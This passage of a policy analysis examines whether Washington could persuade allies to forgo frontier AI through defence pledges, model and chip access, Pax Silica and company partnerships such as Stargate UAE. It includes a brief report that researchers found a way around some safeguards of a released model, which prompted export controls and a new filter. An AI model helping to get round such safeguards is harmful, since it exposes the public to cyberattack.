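Chivvis and colleagues report a growing public belief in several of the seven allies that the United States is less dependable or less likely to defend them. In South Korea, the Asan Institute, a research group in Seoul, found in 2025 that about three-quarters of the public supported the country building its own nuclear weapons. Support was already around 70% in 2022, so Trump's return to office can explain only a small part of it.

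Britain and France, Europe's two nuclear powers, agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their independent forces. They also declared that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. Their forces could supplement American protection of other European countries, but each has only a few hundred warheads, and they would still have to persuade Poland or Finland that they would risk their own cities to defend them. South Korea and Japan have no nuclear-armed ally except the United States.

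These debates are a warning about frontier AI. They have not led any of these allies to build a nuclear bomb, since doing so would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and invite penalties. No comparable treaty prohibits a national AI programme, so a government that lost confidence in Washington could start one with public support and present it as industrial policy.

### Why the alliances may still hold

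The treaties and most deployments remain in place, which is the best evidence against a collapse. Deccan Chronicle's *NATO Doubles Down on Mutual Defence With ‘Ironclad’ Pledge* (2026) reports that NATO members reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 at Ankara. In December 2025 Congress restricted cuts that would leave fewer than 76,000 American troops in Europe or 28,500 in South Korea. Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, so his opponents will have more power there from January 2027. Congress cannot force a president to defend an ally, but it can make withdrawal slower and more difficult.

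Allies are also spending more on defence. NATO's European members and Canada spent $574 billion in 2025, against $838 billion by the United States, according to DW. Their spending rose by more than 19% in a year, and the American share of the total fell from 64% to 59%. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, calculates that they could outspend the United States by the end of the decade if trends continue, although it expects their share to grow more slowly in 2026. Higher spending answers the old American complaint that allies contribute too little, and should make the alliance easier to defend in Washington. But the weapons it buys would also help Europe manage without the United States, so it does not prove that allies trust the United States more.

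The alliances have survived serious quarrels. The United States suspended its ANZUS treaty obligations to New Zealand in 1986 but kept the treaty with Australia. The Philippine alliance practically stopped working when an agreement on American bases expired in 1991. The two governments revived it with a visiting-forces agreement in 1998 and expanded cooperation in 2014, and it then outlasted President Rodrigo Duterte's threats to end parts of it. De Wet treats this record as evidence of resilience. The record is less reassuring for an ally considering an AI bargain, because New Zealand lost its protection and the Philippines waited years for full cooperation to resume.

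American self-interest gives some allies a firmer reason for confidence. Chivvis and colleagues rate seven allies on how much they help the United States compete with China in eight areas, including export controls, chips and military support. Japan can help in all eight and is very important in seven, and the risk that it would drag the United States into a war is low. Australia can help less, and the risk is also low. France, Germany and Britain can do little militarily in the Indo-Pacific but could help with technology and diplomacy.

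Two alliances look less favourable. South Korea requires a major American military investment and could draw the United States into war with North Korea, and perhaps China, though its chip industry strengthens the case for protecting it. The Philippines has a valuable location but offers little else, and could draw the United States into a fight over the South China Sea. The audit supports the view that the burdens and risks of some alliances may outweigh their benefits to the United States, but Chivvis and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They call their ratings subjective, count only the benefits that help against China, and want Washington to keep its alliances.

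An AI agreement with China would change those ratings. Washington would need South Korea to restrain its laboratories and memory-chip exports, whether or not South Korea helped contain China. That would make South Korea more valuable to the United States and give Washington another reason to keep its promise to defend the country, though it could also lead South Korea to ask for more.

### How doubt changes the bargain

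The evidence suggests that an ally should be less certain than it was in 2024 about how the United States would respond to a limited or ambiguous attack, though not that Washington is about to abandon its treaties. Because a commitment to forgo frontier AI might have to last for decades, the ally must also judge how future presidents would act. If each presidential election had a 10% chance of producing a president who would drop the defence promise, the promise would have a 73% chance of surviving three elections and a 59% chance of surviving five.

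Doubt about American protection makes any offer that depends on it less valuable. It also makes having frontier AI at home more valuable, because a state that may have to defend itself has more use for advanced cyber defence, intelligence analysis and weapons design. In the earlier invented example, the ally's own programme was worth 2, and the deal was worth 3 if the American promise had an 80% chance of holding. Suppose doubt cuts that chance to 65% and raises the value of a successful programme from 10 to 12. The deal is then worth 2.25 and the programme 2.6, so the ally refuses. It would still have accepted if only one of these changes had occurred.

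An ally that doubts American defence commitments may still have reasons not to build frontier AI. If it fears depending on an increasingly powerful United States, it might welcome a limit that also stopped American laboratories, and rearmament may leave it little money for a frontier programme. But it would want verification that the United States was observing the limit, and it would value another promise to fight less than benefits that Washington could not easily take back.

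## Access to American models and chips

Access to American AI could replace some of the income and public services a state loses by forgoing frontier AI, which a defence pledge cannot do. The two main forms of access are served models and licensed chips. A served model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Licensed chips go to the customer's own country once the Commerce Department approves the export. Washington can withhold either as easily from a state that keeps its side of a bargain as from one that breaks it.

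Access to a hosted model can be cut off within hours. Refusing chip licences blocks only future shipments, so the harm comes more slowly. Suppose a country has 500,000 chips in use because it buys 100,000 a year and each lasts five years. Two years after Washington stopped issuing licences, it would still have 300,000. These ageing chips would soon fall behind if the frontier kept moving, but they would stay useful for longer under a limit on frontier AI.

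### The controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two models built on the same system, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

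On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

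Four days later the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, several delegates talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) quotes a diplomatic source who said the partners could be countries or companies.

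On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos, but Fable remained unavailable. Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick called them "trusted partners", the status that foreign delegates at Evian had discussed for their own countries. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

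Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and address them
- work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos became available again only to the approved American organisations at first, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for foreign ones.

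### Security reasons and other explanations

The US government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Lutnick's first letter cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from the military intelligence services of adversaries. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said Washington was managing releases carefully so that friends and partners would not come under attack (*The National's US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

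Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, answered that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt almost all new releases. It nonetheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

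The order was also legally unusual. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters restricting chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had taken the view in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A court could eventually narrow the government's power, but a foreign state would be unwise to count on that.

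Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) quotes the policy expert Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the motive was legal harassment or extreme concern for national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. Punishment cannot explain the whole policy, because OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request.

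Neither explanation would reassure an ally. If Washington was punishing Anthropic, the ally lost access because of a domestic dispute, and if Washington acted on security grounds, it may do so again whenever a stronger model appears. In both cases the ally's behaviour made no difference, but a conditional benefit works as an inducement only if good behaviour secures it.

### How allied governments responded

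The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to any that discriminated against trusted partners. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenged Washington to find a more trusted partner than Europe. Bertuzzi reports in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the cut-off confirmed a long-standing European fear of an American "kill switch" and strengthened the case for European technology. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked that partners help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

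These governments kept working with the United States. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the ban still applied to Europeans. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, an executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and build without it where they couldn't. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected more countries to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*).

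The controls lasted 18 days. During an interruption of that length, a company using Fable for routine coding could switch to an older model and lose little, but a government that needed Mythos to find security flaws in its power grid before an attacker did could lose much more. The quick reversal suggests that brief interruptions are a larger risk than permanent exclusion. American companies want foreign customers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the industry has strong reasons to press for restored access.

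### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the main framework through which Washington offers its partners AI technology. Seven states signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The largest group joined around the June summit in Washington. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine parties in that group, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten.

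By then, at least seven of the twelve states that matter most to a limit on frontier AI had joined: the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and India. The European Union signed as a body, but The National's list does not name France separately. The list also omits Canada, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, but it is three names short of the total, so some of the missing states may have joined.

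The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration intend to cooperate along the whole supply chain, from minerals to frontier models. They also intend to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern" and to build data centres free from those countries' control. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, sets no quantities, prices or notice periods. It isn't legally binding, as Paulic notes in *EU member states set to authorise Commission*.

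Under the June controls, Japan, Britain and the other founders lost access to Fable along with everyone else, six months after signing the declaration. Washington broke no legal obligation, because it had promised only to try.

A softer version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government website omits the mention of countries of concern and replaces "coercive" dependencies with "excessive" ones, but keeps the same sentence about access. This suggests that Washington was willing to soften the anti-Chinese language for some governments, but that they would gain no firmer right to American technology.

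Signatories can share in investment projects, and Helberg has announced a scheme to speed their shipments of AI goods through Panama. Sceptics in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* call the grouping largely symbolic and expect any investments to take five to ten years to pay off. Joining can also be unpopular at home. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that French critics called the pact colonisation.

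In June, 35 countries also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict regulation. Helberg said governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". Forgoing frontier AI would be a very strict restriction, so if Washington asked other states to do it, it would have to reverse a position it had just persuaded 35 governments to endorse.

The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and planned five working groups on subjects such as supply-chain security and the use of AI in strategic sectors. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade bans, according to Radar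 Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, did not sign in San Francisco, and neither did the European Union. A Chinese state newspaper attacked the signatories as an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain (Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026).

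### The draft letter on choosing sides

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a State Department draft addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". China had launched WAICO the month before, and Kazakhstan had joined both groups.

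The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington meant to send it or whether officials might still change it, according to TechCentral's version of the story. There appears to be no public confirmation that they sent it.

If they did, the penalty would be exclusion from Pax Silica, which so far offers investment opportunities and a promise to try to provide access. A state with little to lose from exclusion could ignore the threat. The letter would also make a later request from both powers harder to accept, because a government that had just left one power's group to please the other might doubt that the two powers could work together.

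### The American AI export programme

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for a particular country or region. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

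The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights (a model's trained parameters) to much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In March, Carnegie Endowment (2026) described Pax Silica's promise of access as a complete reversal and noted that the programme did not yet have licensing requirements. Three months later, Lutnick's letter imposed a licensing requirement on every foreign user of two models.

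So far the programme seems to have produced more offers than working systems abroad. At the June summit, eleven months after Trump's order, governments agreed only to "explore" exporting AI packages together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The best-known project, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, predates the programme, as OpenAI announced it two months before the order. Packages that win support must still comply with export controls. Cheap loans can make American technology easier to buy, but Washington can still cut off access to it.

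### Access judged by the five tests

| Test | Served models | Licensed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Does the receiver value it? | Yes, if no open-weight model is nearly as good | Yes, especially if it wants to run its own systems |
| Can Washington deliver it? | It can permit access, but companies own the models | It can permit exports, but supply depends on chipmakers |
| Is it conditional? | Yes | Yes, for future shipments |
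| Is it revocable? | Yes, within hours | Only future shipments |
| Does it weaken restraint? | Slightly | Yes, unless inspectors monitor the chips |

Chinese open-weight models lower the value of served access to American models. Lazarus reports in *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (2026) that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Download counts don't measure regular use, and developers often download the same model repeatedly, but the figures show that many users have an alternative.

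A limit on frontier AI would probably make served access to American models even less valuable. If American companies stopped at an agreed ceiling, Chinese and open-weight developers below it could catch up, and a state would have less reason to accept a burden in exchange for American models if it could get equally good ones elsewhere. Served access would be most valuable at the start of an agreement, unless the two powers also limited the release of open-weight models. Chips should keep their value better, since a country needs them to run models from any source.

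Washington's control over exports does not let it guarantee access. It can allow Anthropic to serve a foreign ministry, but Anthropic sets the price and decides how much computing power to reserve. The government could solve this by buying capacity in advance for states that forgo frontier AI, which would be a firmer offer than export permission alone.

The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Evian could also become an inducement. A state would join the list when it accepted inspections and stay on it as long as inspectors found no frontier training. Lutnick's list of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can administer access by name. The scheme would need a different rule for removing names, because a list that one official can change at any time gives a compliant state little assurance of continued access.

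### Making access harder to take back

A treaty could require Washington to keep supplying any state that inspectors had found compliant, to give six months' notice before cutting off access, and to pay compensation if it broke either commitment. Lutnick's letter took effect immediately, so a notice period would have protected allies in June. But foreign users would also have kept access for six months to a model that the government considered dangerous, and a state that secretly resumed frontier training could keep using American technology during the notice period.

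Governments usually handle this conflict with an exception for national security. But Lutnick invoked national security in June, so a broad exception would permit the kind of cut-off the treaty was supposed to prevent. A narrower exception could require the United States to show independent experts a specific danger, restrict only the affected model, and offer the nearest safe substitute.

For better protection, the receiver would need to hold a copy of the model's weights in its own country and be able to run them itself. Reddie points out that the weights of leading closed models normally stay in the United States, and users abroad get only access to the models. Moving the weights to a data centre near Abu Dhabi would change little if an American company still ran the data centre, because Washington could give that company orders.

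If Washington gave another state a model's weights, it would lose most of its control over the model. Fable's safeguards include separate filters that block dangerous requests, and a government with the weights could switch those filters off. Without them, a local copy of Fable might be close to Mythos, since the two share an underlying model. The state could also train the model further or let it be stolen, and the United States could not take it back if the state broke the agreement. A neutral body could instead hold an encrypted copy of an older model and release it only if Washington cut off a compliant state. The older model would be worse than the service the state had lost, but it would keep the state's hospitals and tax office running.

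Stockpiled chips would let a state run such a copy, or an open-weight model, after its access was cut off. Unlike a promise, chips would not depend on Washington's cooperation once they were delivered. But they can also train models, and in just over a day a reserve of 10,000 H100s could reach the training compute ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

The earlier invented example shows how a reserve of chips could make the deal harder to accept. The state accepted the deal if the promise was at least 60% likely to hold. If the reserve reduced its loss from a broken promise from 1 to 0, the required likelihood would fall to 50%. But if the reserve also raised its own programme's chance of success from 30% to 40%, the required likelihood would rise to 75%. Continuous inspection could prevent this by making it hard to use the reserve for training unnoticed. The reserve should also be only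 large enough to keep essential services running while the state found another supplier.

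## National AI partnerships led by companies

The US government decides whether companies may export American AI, but the companies own the models and negotiate many of the deals. OpenAI has offered governments national partnerships since May 2025 through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Companies and governments often call such deals "sovereign AI", a term that can mean four different things.

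### Four meanings of sovereign AI

| Meaning | What the state gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data kept at home | Its own privacy law and courts cover the records | Any say in whether the model runs |
| A data centre at home | Jobs, and a building it can inspect or shut down | The model, and the next generation of chips |
| A locally adapted model | Better answers in its own language and about its own laws | Ownership of the underlying model |
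| Control over whether the service runs | A service that no foreign government or company can switch off | Usually, a model as good as the best |

OpenAI's plan for Germany mainly concerns data and legal oversight. The software company SAP would offer OpenAI's models to government agencies through a cloud that meets German standards. In Australia, the models would run in a data centre in Sydney. In Estonia, OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT for schools. None of these arrangements would let the host government keep the service running if OpenAI or the US government wanted to stop it. A state comes closest to that control by running an open-weight model on its own chips with its own staff, though it will eventually need new chips.

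People in Britain disagree about how much control over AI the country needs. The industry group techUK argues in *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* that data residency "is not the same as control" and that a state must be able to check independently what a system does. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, wants Britain to have its own AI so that nobody can cut off its access. The British AI minister's definition, quoted in Chambers' *What is sovereign AI and what is safe AI use*, requires only enough "strategic leverage" to ensure continued access to critical inputs. Britain could meet that definition without its own frontier model if it supplied something the United States needed. This kind of leverage may be the most realistic protection available to a state that gives up frontier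 training.

### What OpenAI offers and what it has delivered

When it launched the programme, OpenAI (2025) offered to help countries build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and cultures, and set up start-up funds with both local and OpenAI money. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building AI data centres. OpenAI said these investments would support "continued US-led AI leadership". It promised to coordinate with the US government and aimed to start with ten projects.

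By January 2026, OpenAI had partnerships in eleven countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (OpenAI, *Ending the Capability Overhang*, 2026). The emphasis was already moving from data centres to everyday use. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the partnership programme, announced new schemes for education, health, job skills, cybersecurity and disaster response in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). The first education partners were seven countries and an association of Italian universities.

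| Country | Plan | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1-gigawatt cluster | First 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026 |
| Norway | 230 megawatts, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 | Microsoft took the capacity in April 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 8,000 chips, rising to 31,000 | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 |
| Australia | Campus in Sydney costing A$7 billion | Planned as of January 2026 |
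| South Korea | Computing capacity with Samsung and SK | Planned as of January 2026 |
| Argentina | New data-centre capacity | Planned as of January 2026 |
| Estonia | ChatGPT in secondary schools | In use |
| Malta | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Agreed in May 2026 |
| Chile | Training for civil servants, help for start-ups | Non-binding memorandum signed in November 2026 |

Services have reached users faster than data centres have opened. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports that the Estonian scheme covers more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. The Norwegian and British data centres fared worse, partly because OpenAI had committed to so little.

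In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI said only that it "welcomes the opportunity" to be an early customer of the data centre, which Nscale and Aker would own. OpenAI never reached an agreement with Nscale, and nine months after the announcement Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional chips there (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI now plans to lease capacity at the site through Microsoft, which costs it less (Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*). Norway is still getting a data centre, so losing the original customer may matter little to it.

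The British project was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation when it paused the project, but it was also cutting its spending plans before going public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). It had cut its worldwide infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion (The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*).

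The newest agreement, with Chile's science ministry, commits OpenAI to even less. The two will explore uses of AI in the ministry's paperwork, but their memorandum contains no investment or purchasing commitment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). The US Commerce Department's AI export programme backs the deal, and its support may help OpenAI find customers, but it doesn't make the memorandum binding on the United States.

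### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first Stargate cluster outside the United States. It is the most important test of these partnerships because the Emirates are among the twelve states that matter most to a limit on frontier AI. The 1-gigawatt cluster is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

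Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* reports that G42, an Emirati AI company, builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the network, and SoftBank also backs the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, so a deal with the company is close to a deal with the state.

In December 2025 the builders expected to finish the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By the following June the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi this year* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which the group updated on 18 November 2026, lists no operating capacity, but its latest satellite picture was a year old. Epoch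 AI made these projections:

| | First phase | Full cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date | December 2026 | January 2028 |
| Power for computing equipment | 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 2,021,000 |
| Capital cost | $7.6 billion | $37.9 billion |

Computing power would grow eightfold while electricity use grew only fivefold, because newer chips do more work per watt. For the same reason, the Norwegian site should have slightly more computing power than the first phase in Abu Dhabi while using less than half the electricity, based on projections in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*. An agreement that limited data centres only by their power supply would therefore allow more computing power with every generation of chips.

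The Emirates need American licences for those chips. The May 2025 deal was reported to allow the country to import up to 500,000 AI chips a year (ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*). Epoch AI gives a figure of 100,000 a year for G42 or Oracle, which may be their share of the national total. If each chip did the work of two and a half H100s, one year's supply of 100,000 would fill the first phase. Washington has approved exports of advanced chips to G42, according to the promotional site UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*. The rest of the cluster will need more shipments and probably newer chips, and Washington can reconsider the deal each time.

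The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). For every dollar they put into the Abu Dhabi campus, they would put another into AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). Reuters puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion, so if Emirati investors paid for all of it, they would have to invest another $30 billion in the United States.

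Ordinary users may get less from the deal than early reports suggested. Axios reported that everyone in the Emirates would receive ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and give people the ability to use its technology.

### Gulf data centres in the war with Iran

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The real site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran also attacked. The base may bring better air defences, but it also gives an enemy another reason to attack the area.

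Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country instead of building it on one 26-square-kilometre site, according to people who spoke to Reuters. They are also considering underground halls, missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. The most sensitive data, including military data, might be stored inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with extra protection. G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

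These precautions would make a limit on frontier AI harder to verify. Inspectors could watch one large campus more easily than a dozen smaller sites, and satellites cannot see inside an underground hall. A state might have good military reasons for hiding its data centres, so inspectors could not treat secrecy as a sign of cheating. An agreement would need to give inspectors access to protected sites without revealing details that would help an attacker.

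The war also makes any promise of computing power in the Gulf depend on a promise of defence. OpenAI cannot defend its servers against missiles, and the Emirates have neither an American defence treaty nor an executive order like the one covering Qatar. OpenAI said that Stargate UAE could serve an area within 2,000 miles that is home to up to half the world's population. An attack on Abu Dhabi could therefore disrupt hospitals or schools in a country that had no part in the war, unless the supplier kept spare capacity elsewhere. Servers in the United States would be safer from Iranian missiles, but Washington could cut foreign users off from them just as easily.

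OpenAI remains interested in the Gulf despite the danger. In November 2026 it signed four deals in Abu Dhabi, including one on government services and education (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) reports that funds in the region were also discussing whether to join a financing round worth $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI may be raising money from the same country it is selling services to.

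### Who stands behind the promise

No single party can guarantee the service.

| What the service needs | Who can promise it |
|---|---|
| Permission to export chips and serve models | The US government |
| New chips | Nvidia and its suppliers |
| A working model and the staff to run it | OpenAI |
| Land, electricity and permits | The host government |
| Defence against attack | The host government and any ally it has |

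A contract between OpenAI and a foreign ministry would not bind the US Commerce Department. The export controls of June 2026 showed how quickly Washington can stop an American company from serving foreigners. A company would normally refuse to compensate customers for an interruption ordered by its own government. The customer would then have to seek redress from Washington, which would not be a party to the contract.

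The US government does not own the models either. As techUK points out, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, even the US military faced losing an AI system that it used throughout its operations and could not adequately replace.

The US government may also use a technology deal to seek unrelated concessions. In September 2025 it signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain, an informal memorandum covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. The deal stalled almost immediately over farm products, online safety rules and Britain's tax on large digital companies, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Talks restarted in 2026, but disputes over tax and online safety continued. A state that forgoes frontier AI would want a guarantee that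 its benefits depend only on the results of inspections, and not on unrelated policies such as taxes.

Emirati investment gives OpenAI a reason to lobby for the Emirates in Washington, which makes the promise somewhat more reliable. But the American data centres that the Emirates pay for are subject to American courts and sanctions. If relations broke down, the Emirates could lose access to both the technology and the money they invested.

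A stronger arrangement would pair the company's contract with an agreement between the two governments. The US government would promise to keep licensing the service while the host complied, and to find another American supplier if the original one left. Microsoft's arrival in Norway suggests replacing a supplier is feasible when the data centre is attractive. It would be harder in a poor country that no other company wanted to serve, so the US government might have to pay the replacement.

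### Could such a deal reward restraint?

OpenAI's descriptions of its eleven partnerships mention no promise by a host to forgo frontier training. Some of the deals support the opposite aim. The planned capacity in South Korea would "power model development", and the Emirati partnership includes research on Arabic-language models.

School and health services are much more compatible with a limit on frontier AI than data centres are. Estonia's teachers can use ChatGPT without gaining the chips or expertise to train a rival. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have about as much computing power as one of the EU's planned gigafactories. It could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues in just over an hour, even if its operators intend it mainly for running models.

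OpenAI might resist a limit because it has a commercial interest in selling ever more capable models. But it also argues that there is a "capability overhang", a gap between what models can do and how people use them, which suggests that existing models could remain valuable under a limit. It found that heavy users of ChatGPT's paid Plus plan used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as typical users did. Among active users of its business version, 19% had never used data analysis. These figures don't measure economic benefit, and OpenAI gains when people use its products more. Still, if countries use only a fraction of what today's models can do, helping them use more could be worth a lot even after models stopped improving.

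The Emirati deal shows that an offer of chips can persuade a state without a defence treaty to make a difficult political commitment. But the United States asked the Emirates to give up Chinese AI, not frontier training. The Emirates have also invested in American data centres, which gives them a financial stake in the AI race. A limit on frontier training could reduce the value of those investments, and the Emirates might ask for compensation.

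The United States could still change the terms, since about seven-eighths of the cluster's projected computing power would arrive after the first phase. It could make export licenses for the later chips conditional on the Emirates accepting continuous inspection and agreeing not to train or host frontier models.

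## The American campaign against Huawei in 5G networks

The United States spent years urging governments to keep Huawei out of their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks before it asked the United Arab Emirates to give up Chinese AI. The Huawei campaign is the closest recent test of whether the United States can persuade its partners to give up a technology. But a country that excluded Huawei could still build a 5G network with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, whereas a country that forgoes frontier AI gives up the capability itself.

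### The security argument and the tools

A mobile network has two main parts. The access network connects phones by radio, mostly through base stations, and the core identifies users and routes their calls and data. The manufacturer usually maintains the equipment and updates its software for years. American officials argued that the Chinese government could make Huawei use this role to spy on its customers or disrupt their networks.

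Huawei denies spying for China. According to NDTV, it said Washington wanted to hold back its growth because no American company could match its range at a competitive price. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that no American company sold a complete 5G system. A ban would therefore mainly benefit European and South Korean manufacturers, though the United States could still gain from weakening a leading Chinese company.

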